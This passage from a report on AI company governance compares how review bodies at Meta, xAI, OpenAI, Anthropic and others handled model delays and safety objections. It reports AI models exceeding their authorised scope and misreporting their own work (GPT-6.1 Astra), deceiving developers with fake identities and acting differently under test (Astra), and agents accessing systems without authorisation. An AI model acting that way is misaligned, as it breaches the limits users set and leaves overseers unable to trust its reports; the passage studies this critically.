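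The two best-known tests of Meta's internal reviews came in 2025, before the current framework. Neither concerned catastrophic risk, and both became public when journalists obtained internal documents.

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, and to write false statements about people if it acknowledged that the statements were untrue. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to Reuters, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

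Several departments and an ethicist had therefore reviewed the rules. Whether anyone objected is unknown. An example is easy to miss in such a long document, but the reviewers should have read the passages about children with particular care.

Questions from Reuters prompted Meta to remove those passages, which a spokesman called mistaken and inconsistent with company policy. Later that month, after US senators also demanded answers, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have romantic conversations with teenagers.

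Neither system described above was designed to catch this problem. The Oversight Board hears cases about content on Meta's platforms and does not approve chatbots, while the framework covers only catastrophes. Under the 2026 framework, however, Meta promises to publish a "model spec", a description of how each frontier model should behave, and to report how well the model follows it. If the spec is detailed enough, outsiders will be able to object to a bad rule without waiting for a leak.

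### Automated risk reviews

Meta also reviews ordinary product changes, such as a new feature on Instagram. On 31 May 2025 NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, human reviewers checked changes for problems such as privacy violations and harm to minors, and had to approve them before a wide release.

Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision from an AI. The decision lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet before launch, and the team itself confirms that it has met them. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated issues. But the documents indicated that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

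Automation makes sense for routine changes, and Microsoft partly automates its own reviews of generative AI products. But it may prevent a risky product from ever reaching a human reviewer. The people who fill in the questionnaire want to launch their product, and they may not recognise a privacy or safety problem. They could answer every question honestly and still omit a fact that a specialist would have asked about.

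In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. In an internal memo quoted in press reports, an executive said that better technical controls had reduced the need for some of those jobs. The 2026 framework still describes a mandatory risk review for launches across the company, but not how often a person carries it out. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta has automated 90% of these reviews, or how many of the automated decisions a human later reversed.

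### xAI's risk framework

xAI discloses less than Meta about who makes its decisions. Musk founded the company in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up this status in May 2024. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a revision within three months and delivered it in August.

That version, the *Risk Management Framework*, set some unusually specific limits. Grok was to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether a model lies under pressure. The first limit is fairly demanding, but the second is much looser, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still meet it.

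The framework was vaguer about who could stop a release. xAI intended to appoint "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular dangers, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but that responsibility does not in itself include the authority to stop a release. In June 2026 the framework still identified no one with that authority. No ethics board or safety committee at xAI is publicly known.

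xAI does have some internal checks. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, said that the change had bypassed its review process, and promised additional checks.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X, the social network that had merged with xAI earlier that year, made it easier to edit other people's photos with Grok. Users asked the chatbot to undress women and, in some cases, children, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

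| Date in 2026 | Government action | What X and xAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 January | | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing |
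| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | |

The first restriction left the harmful feature in place for anyone who paid. The second dealt with the problem itself, but X and xAI announced it only after two countries had blocked Grok and Britain had opened an investigation. Government and public pressure probably led to the second restriction, although the events are too close together to separate one regulator's influence from another's. When Reuters journalists tested Grok after the announcement, it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

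In February *The Washington Post* reported that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce such images. It also reported that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. If the report is right, management ignored an internal objection. But the warnings came from staff rather than a standing review body. Without the dates or wording of the warnings, outsiders can't tell exactly what the staff asked for or how management answered.

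The Oversight Board dealt with a similar harm at Meta a few months later. *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* (Moon, 2026) describes the board's suggestions for making sexualised deepfakes easier for ordinary people to report. Meta then had 60 days to respond publicly. X has no equivalent body, and the Oversight Board wrote in its five-year review that no other platform had taken similar steps.

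### Why a missing board prevents assessment

A company without a public review board may still review its products carefully. It might keep a committee confidential so its members can speak freely, or rely on a few specialists who meet whenever a model is ready.

Much of what the public knows about reviews at Meta and xAI comes from cases where the reviews failed. Journalists had little reason to write about any chatbot rule that Meta's ethicist had quietly corrected, and xAI mentioned its process for checking instructions because someone had bypassed it. Many of the known cases at Google and IBM, by contrast, are refusals that managers chose to describe. The public record would therefore make Google look better than Meta even if their reviewers were equally good.

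Outsiders also can't judge a company's response without knowing what reviewers asked for. X and xAI may have restricted Grok on 14 January because a safety team had asked for it two weeks earlier, which would be a slow response to an objection. Or Musk or another executive may have decided that morning, without any objection from reviewers. A public board could have published its request, as Axon's did, or its members could have resigned in protest.

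Meta could fill part of this gap without creating a new body. Each preparedness report could include when either officer asked for more tests or stronger safeguards, and what the developers changed as a result. xAI would first have to identify who has the authority to make such requests.

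## Models delayed, restricted or withheld in 2025 and 2026, and who decided

OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike xAI, have published rules on who can approve or stop a release. Between June 2025 and September 2026 the two companies delayed, restricted or cancelled several models, but no review body is known to have asked for any of these measures. Executives or staff announced most of them, and the White House was responsible for two.

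### Four causes of delay

Models often come out late for ordinary reasons, such as a training run that goes badly. When a company holds back a model because of its risks, there are four main causes to consider:

- **A review body's objection.** The best evidence is a dated request, or testimony like Kolter's about the two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested.
- **A rule in a safety framework.** Tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, or might have, and a published rule requires the company to wait.
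- **Management's choice.** Executives hold the model back although no rule, review body or government has required it.
- **Government pressure.** Officials ask for a delay or order one.

The causes can overlap. A committee may object because the company has broken a rule, and executives may act voluntarily because they expect an order. A useful test is whether the company would have released the model on time without a given cause.

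| Model | Expected release | What happened | Who announced or ordered it | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | June 2025 | Released on 5 August 2025 | Altman | Management's choice |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No known public date | Selected partners only, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Management's choice |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos | Already in use | Suspended in June 2026 | The White House | Government pressure |
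| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | Partners first, with a public launch set for 9 July | Altman, to staff | Government pressure |
| GPT-6 Astra | No known public date | Slowed in August 2026, released on 3 September | OpenAI | A framework rule, then management's choice |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026 | Cancelled on 28 September | OpenAI's head of safety systems | Probably management's choice |

### OpenAI's open-weight model

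Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't withdraw it later or force users to keep its safeguards, so a proper review has to happen before release.

OpenAI planned to release its first open model in years in early summer 2025. On 10 June Altman postponed it until later in the summer, explaining that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI's open model is delayed*). His reason concerned improving the product and was unrelated to safety.

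The second delay did concern safety. On 11 July, about a week before the new launch date, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. The company released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August. It reported that the Safety Advisory Group had examined tests in which staff retrained the model to be more dangerous. The group concluded that even this version stayed below the High threshold.

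A review body therefore examined the model, but it isn't known whether that body asked for the extra time or only reviewed the results. The directors' committee might also have been involved. The July 2025 delay could plausibly match one of the committee's two requests, because it is the only delay in the table that OpenAI announced for safety reasons during the period when the committee probably made them. But OpenAI could also have delayed other models without announcing it.

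### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, instead of releasing it to everyone. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily make such decisions. Neither the Long-Term Benefit Trust nor the board's safety and risk committee is known to have asked for the restriction.

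Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, which suggests the company chose to be cautious. Anthropic had already rolled back, in February 2026, its commitment to pause training models that outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

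In June the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable and Mythos because officials feared that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find and exploit software flaws. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) described the order as an emergency export control directive that forced the company to take both models offline. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that officials eased the restrictions around the start of July.

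On 24 June, OpenAI's Sam Altman told employees that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the Trump administration had asked for a staggered release. He wrote in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, and that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. The White House cleared the model after technical tests, and OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July.

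The cause of GPT-5.6's delay is clearer than that of any other OpenAI delay. OpenAI agreed to the request but said the practice should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. The company was unlikely to complain if its own reviewers had wanted the delay. The model had presumably passed OpenAI's internal review or was about to, so the delay is weak evidence of how strict that review was.

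### The slowdown of Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a delay that a safety framework required. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI later explained in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the framework required safeguards even for internal use, and that the company had paused any work that didn't comply.

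Part of the slowdown was a two-week training pause in response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI did not cite a framework rule as the reason for the pause, and management probably chose it. OpenAI reported that it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

The government doesn't seem to have asked for the slowdown. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans to delay the release.

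OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. According to Semafor, OpenAI at first limited access to businesses, which could use the model to fix their own vulnerabilities. OpenAI had not announced a release date before August, so the actual delay could have been shorter or longer than 27 days.

The framework explains the start of the slowdown better than its end. OpenAI had set no standard in advance for safeguards at the Critical threshold, so someone had to judge when the new safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's main announcements about Astra in August and September don't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. The Safety Advisory Group was probably involved, since its job is to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it isn't known to have objected to anything.

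OpenAI had evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to get into off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But on 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it described as real.

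The two sets of tests were different, so both results can be right. On 9 September, before the institute reported, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Whoever approved the release on 3 September may therefore not have fully understood how Astra would behave.

On 14 August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two and a half weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. The statements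 don't conflict, because Anthropic could choose to pause without being required to. If no rule required the pause, management probably made the decision. It isn't known whether the pause delayed a release.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October. It had released GPT-6 Astra 25 days earlier. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, first reported the cancellation, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

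Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor on deception and on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. The scope authorization problems were that it went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

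The two problems are worse together. Suppose a user asks the model to tidy a spreadsheet of customers' addresses. Without asking, the model uploads the file to an outside data-cleaning website, then reports that it did all the work itself. The upload breaches the customers' privacy, and the false report keeps the user from finding out. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, also thought the combination was potentially dangerous.

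Jain's account is unusually specific for an unreleased model, because companies normally publish test results only for models they release. It omits the scores, so outsiders don't know how much worse GPT-6.1 was or what result would have been good enough. Jain said only that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story published by NPR. The results were probably awkward for OpenAI, which had praised GPT-6 Astra earlier that month for staying within its authorised scope.

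The *Journal* wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while the Associated Press called it a delay. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety problems. So OpenAI cancelled this version, but a later one might offer users many of the same capabilities.

Far less is known about how OpenAI made the decision. The *Journal* and the Associated Press both reported that researchers raised concerns during internal testing. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the researchers weren't acting as a review body, so their concerns don't count as an objection by one. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he named would normally decide.

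There are at least three ways the concerns could have led to the cancellation:

1. Researchers reported the results to Jain and other managers, who dropped the model before any formal review.
2. The Safety Advisory Group found the safeguards inadequate, and Altman or his delegate accepted its recommendation.
3. The Safety and Security Committee used its power to halt the release, or made it clear that it would.

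The first seems most likely, because every public account begins with the researchers and ends with a manager. But the evidence against the other two is weak. If the committee had stopped GPT-6.1, OpenAI might have said so to show regulators that its directors had stepped in. But the committee's proceedings are confidential, and its two earlier requests for delay became public only when Kolter testified, so it could have stopped the model without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

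The committee's involvement is therefore unknown. Even if it took no formal action, managers may have dropped the model because they expected the committee to reject it.

A framework rule could also have contributed to the decision. The framework's thresholds cover a model's capabilities, not its honesty, but OpenAI had written on 1 September that a model as capable as Astra needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions as well as against malicious users. GPT-6.1 was more capable overall than GPT-6 Astra, so the same requirement probably applied to it. If so, its tendency to exceed its instructions was a reason under the framework to hold it back. Jain's quoted remarks don't cite a rule, so the decision is still better described as management's choice.

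OpenAI cancelled the model at a time of government pressure. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. It announced the cancellation a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. No official is known to have asked OpenAI to cancel the model, and Jackson described the decision as "seemingly unilateral". But the timing gave the company good reason not to release a model with these faults.

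### Restraint or publicity

The main reason to see these decisions as restraint is that they had large drawbacks for OpenAI. The company reported that its new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to its research. It estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 the day before its annual developer conference, where it would presumably have liked to present a new model. Some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic.

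Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the August pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long the delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, also considered OpenAI's effort legitimate, but he thought the company had a more self-interested motive too, because more of its researchers would leave if it didn't pause. If he is right, employees were influencing the release schedule without sitting on any review body.

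There are also reasons to suspect the companies' motives. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan observed that they seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising the model's power. By the time Astra came out, the slowdown had given it weeks of publicity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" and suggested that people might one day see it as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

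Jackson doubted that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 to attract investors and public interest, but expected people to say so. Many people who work on AI sincerely believe it is dangerous, and investors seemed to be reacting badly to the talk of safety problems. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that some of Anthropic's investors had wanted its chief executive to tone down his warnings, although another investor found them credible.

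The suspicion that companies delay models for publicity fits some cases better than others. Astra's slowdown drew a lot of attention, and customers had the model within a month. OpenAI gave up a finished product when it dropped GPT-6.1, and Jain's explanation was unflattering, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work. The two delays Kolter described are the hardest to explain as publicity because OpenAI didn't publicise them. A company can also delay a model for good reasons and then use the announcement for publicity.

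### Whether companies should decide

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for dropping GPT-6.1 but found it "incredibly worrying" that the company could make that decision itself. Jackson's argument was partly about OpenAI's record, as the company had repeatedly failed to contain its models. When its agents accessed the Australian government's medical data, OpenAI seemingly took weeks to tell officials.

Jackson argued that any developer has a financial reason to release models too early, because whoever has the best model on the market earns more. Jackson also suggested that Anthropic might take advantage of a delay at OpenAI, and that Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had strong incentives to ignore safety concerns to catch up. Jackson therefore wanted a regulatory framework that would let governments assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

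More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies rather than ad hoc decisions. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems immediately.

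One argument against slowing down is that defenders need better AI to protect themselves from other people's AI. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered this the strongest case for continuing to train smarter models quickly, but warned that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The argument is weaker for a model like GPT-6.1, because it is risky for defenders to give an agent access to sensitive systems if it exceeds its instructions and doesn't report it.

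The events of June are a more practical reason for caution about Jackson's proposal, because they showed that a government free of the commercial conflict of interest can still make decisions that nobody outside can check. The US government decided who could use GPT-5.6, but it was unclear what its customer-by-customer vetting involved. By August the administration had briefed some companies on a voluntary review process, but it had not published the details, and companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would examine the models.

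Government reviewers would also need evidence on more than cybersecurity. Officials delayed GPT-5.6 over cybersecurity, but OpenAI's own researchers found the faults in GPT-6.1 by testing whether it was honest and stayed within its instructions. A regulator that tested only for hacking ability might have approved GPT-6.1. Jackson's proposal could still work if developers had to give the regulator all their test results, including those for models they decided not to release.

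## How to compare responsiveness across companies

To compare how companies respond to their review bodies, an outsider would need to know how many products or models each body reviewed, what it objected to and what the company did next. None of the companies publishes all three. Microsoft, for example, gives totals but not outcomes. Axon's old board described how the company responded but didn't say how many products it had reviewed.

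The table below shows what is public about each body. A body marked "not disclosed" in the objections column may still have objected.

| Company | Review body | Kind | Meetings | Known objections | Known responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axon | AI ethics board, 2018–2022 | Advisory panel | Two full meetings a year | Face matching (2019), two products (2020), Taser drone (2022) | Mostly followed until 2022; drone vote overridden, then project paused after resignations |
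| Axon | Ethics and Equity Advisory Council | Advisory panel | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Google | External advisory council, 2019 | Advisory panel | Never met | None | None |
| Google | ATRC, Iced Tea and Lemonaid | Management committees | Not disclosed | At least seven refusals or restrictions, 2018–2022 | No known override |
| Google | Responsible Innovation team, until 2024 | Management committee | Not disclosed | Two reviewers opposed releasing Bard (2023) | Released as an experiment |
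| Google DeepMind | Launch Review forum | Probably a management committee | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Council | Management committee | Quarterly | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | Sensitive-uses reviewers | Management committee | Not disclosed | Face recognition at traffic stops (undated), Custom Neural Voice (until 2021) | Customer dropped the first; Microsoft restricted the second |
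| Microsoft and OpenAI | Deployment Safety Board | Probably a management committee | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Microsoft bypassed its review in 2022 |
| IBM | AI Ethics Board | Management committee | Not disclosed | Fever detection (2020) | Client's request declined |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Management committee | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Board committee | Not disclosed | Two formal requests for delay; models and dates not disclosed | No pushback, according to its chair |
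| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Oversight trust | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Board committee | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Oversight Board (content, not models) | Advisory panel on policy; binding rulings on posts | Not disclosed; 65 decisions in 2024 | 317 recommendations by August 2025 | 34% demonstrably carried out, at least in part |
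| xAI | None known | None known | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Only two of these bodies, Axon's old board and Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, have a publicly known schedule of regular meetings. The council meets twice as often as the board did but has raised no publicly known objections, while the board's objections are among the best documented in the table. Two bodies are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a body can meet often without leaving a public record of objections.

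Some of these objections became public only through a leak or a lawsuit. If Musk hadn't sued OpenAI, the row for its Safety and Security Committee would probably look the same as the rows for Anthropic's trust and committee.

### Why raw counts mislead

Suppose two equally strict boards each object to 10% of what they review. One reviews three models a year and the other reviews 450 customer projects. On average, the first will object about once every three years and the second 45 times a year. The counts would make the second board look far stricter, although it only reviews more cases.

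Staff may also fix problems before the formal review, which leaves the board less reason to object. A company with excellent safety staff could therefore have fewer objections than a careless one. GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example of this distortion. If OpenAI's managers dropped the model before any review body considered it, no body's count of objections includes that decision, though it was one of the strictest known in 2026.

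A third problem is that publicity depends partly on whether staff feel free to speak. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had published its own by June 2026, but the other seven companies in the institute's latest index had not. The index's reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person can say against the company. Employees who see this may be less willing to reveal that management ignored a warning. A published policy helps only to a limited extent, since it mostly covers how to raise concerns inside the company.

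Response rates have a similar weakness, because they count every request equally. If one company follows nine of its board's ten requests, all for clearer labels on AI-made images, its rate is 90%. If another follows one of two, but that request delays its main product by six months, its rate is only 50%, even though it gave up much more. It would be fairer to compare equally demanding requests, such as delays with delays, after checking whether a government or a framework rule was the real cause of each company's response.

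### How much silence tells an outsider

A board's lack of objections is some evidence that it is lax, and a simple calculation can show how strong that evidence is. In this invented example, a strict board objects to 10% of releases and a lax one to 1%, and each decision is independent.

The strict board has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of raising nothing in ten releases, and the lax board has about a 90% chance (0.99^10). Silence is therefore about 2.6 times as likely from the lax board. An outsider who began by thinking the two kinds of board equally likely should now think there is about a 72% chance that the silent board is lax and a 28% chance that it is strict.

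An objection is much stronger evidence than a silent release:

| Objections in ten releases | Chance with a strict board | Chance with a lax board | What the result favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35% | 90% | Lax, by 2.6 to 1 |
| One | 39% | 9% | Strict, by 4.2 to 1 |
| Two | 19% | 0.4% | Strict, by 47 to 1 |

An objection is ten times as likely from the strict board as from the lax one, but a release without an objection is only 1.1 times as likely from the lax board. It would therefore take 32 releases in a row without an objection to favour "lax" by more than 20 to 1, which is almost 11 years at three releases a year.

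These figures assume that every objection becomes public. If the public hears about only one in five, the strict board's visible rate falls to 2% and the lax board's to 0.2%. Ten releases without a public objection then favour "lax" by only 1.2 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Anthropic's trust and committee are probably closer to this case, because neither is known to publish its objections. Early fixes can also weaken the evidence. If staff fix nine-tenths of the problems before a strict board can object to them, the board will object to about 1% of releases, the same rate as a lax one.

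Kolter's testimony is easier to interpret because he described the committee's formal requests under oath, but the number of releases it reviewed is unknown. With these invented rates, two objections would favour "strict" by about 7 to 1 if the committee reviewed 30 releases, be about even at 50, and favour "lax" by more than 100 to 1 at 100. The committee mainly considers major releases and had held its power to delay for only 20 months, so the number may well be below 50. If so, its two requests are decent evidence that it isn't lax, at least by this definition.

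Real boards don't behave this neatly. The same fault can appear in several models, so one objection makes another more likely, and a board may become stricter after an accident. The definition also covers only how often a board objects, not whether it objects to the right things, so a board that demanded a week's delay for a random tenth of models would count as strict.

### What outside ratings measure

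Several organisations have tried to compare companies by scoring their published rules. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute included a detailed table on risk governance, with scores for five developers. These are the criteria closest to the work of review bodies:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management risk committee that meets regularly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
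| Committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Protocol for deciding whether to go ahead | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Board committee that oversees risk decisions | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| External auditors | 75% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Risk governance overall | 48% | 38% | 16% | 15% | 23% |

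Four of the five developers scored zero in the first row, but this doesn't show that they lacked active committees. The percentages come from SaferAI, which read each company's safety framework and scored it on 65 criteria. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained that 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, while 100% means exemplary implementation. A company whose committee meets regularly could therefore score zero if its framework doesn't mention the committee.

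Scores also depend on how a committee is defined. OpenAI scored 0% for having a risk committee that meets regularly but 90% for having a committee that advises management, presumably because of its Safety Advisory Group. A reader who saw only the first score would think OpenAI had no such group.

The first row also has little effect on a company's total score. The criterion makes up a quarter of the decision-making score, which is a quarter of the risk governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that set up a model committee would gain at most 1.6 percentage points overall.

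xAI's results show the danger of scoring documents. It got 40% for decision-making, against 28% for OpenAI, mainly because its framework promised clear "risk owners" and procedures for handling incidents. That framework was still a draft, and xAI's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of that year. OpenAI already had a committee of directors that could delay a release, but its score for that is in another part of the table.

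SaferAI's later study of twelve companies, by Stelling and colleagues, also used 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. The gap was widest in risk governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. This is encouraging because a company can set up a committee or hire an auditor without waiting for a scientific advance. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what their frameworks promise, and that the scoring involved subjective judgment.

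The latest edition of the institute's index, published in July 2026, uses a different method. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence comes from public sources up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. SaferAI supplied evidence on safety frameworks but didn't do the scoring.

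| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | F |

The index doesn't grade Microsoft, IBM or Axon, so it can't be used to compare all the companies in the first table. It also has no separate score for regular meetings, so it doesn't show whether the four zeros of 2025 have improved. The last column may mislead readers because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, while the panel considered who approves a release when it graded safety frameworks.

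None of the 37 indicators measures how a company responded to its own reviewers. The closest is a new one on major safety incidents, which covers what a company did after its products caused harm or nearly did. Another records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, but that is a policy position and has little to do with how well the company reviews its models.

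The written comments are more useful than the grades for comparing responsiveness. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind clarify who has the authority to decide. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. When a company weakens a pledge, review bodies have one less promise to hold management to.

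The main limitation, which the institute acknowledged, is that companies control most of the evidence. The institute often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but says little about them, and it has to assume that official statements are true.

### Sharma's three tests

Sharma, who has written a book on AI and company boards, proposed a different approach in the *Fortune* article about Anthropic's share offering. Investors, Sharma said, should imagine a chief executive who has promised customers a model and reserved the computing power for it, while the safety team wants more time to test it. Sharma suggested three tests of whether the company could accept the delay.

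The first test is authority to pause work. The company should specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what has to change before work restarts and who can override it. If someone overrides a pause, the company should name that person and give the reasons before the release. OpenAI passes much of this test on paper, since its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model. It did less well on the conditions for restarting, because it had not specified safeguards in advance for a model as dangerous as Astra. At xAI, outsiders can't identify who has the authority to pause.

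The second test is whether the company can afford to delay a launch. Sharma wants the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay before the company approves a launch. The exercise would show which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to its cash, forecasts and staff pay. Ninety days is meant as a stress test, and a real delay could be shorter or longer. If the exercise shows that a delay would cause a financial crisis, the committee's power to pause is much weaker than it seems. No developer covered here is known to have published such a calculation. One from Anthropic would be particularly informative, given how much computing the company has committed to buy.

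The third is consequences for bypassing the rules. Management should have to report any bypass promptly to the responsible committee of directors, with a plan to correct it, and the people who authorised the bypass should face clear penalties. Sharma also wanted business customers to negotiate for notice when a developer weakens a promised protection, and for a way out of the contract where feasible. The obvious case to apply this to is Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, for which no penalty is publicly known.

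Outsiders can apply these tests before any dispute, even to a company with no known objections. The tests also cover the pressures that make executives reject advice, which a count of meetings leaves out. But they measure only whether a company could respond well, so a company might pass all three with a committee that never asks for anything.

Investors probably won't insist on these requirements either. Sharma argued that protecting a business can mean missing a quarter's revenue target, which is true if a dangerous release would ruin the company. But many harms from AI would fall on people who own no shares in the company, and an investor who plans to sell in six months may prefer the release. That is a reason to put some of the requirements into law.

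### What companies have to disclose or have audited

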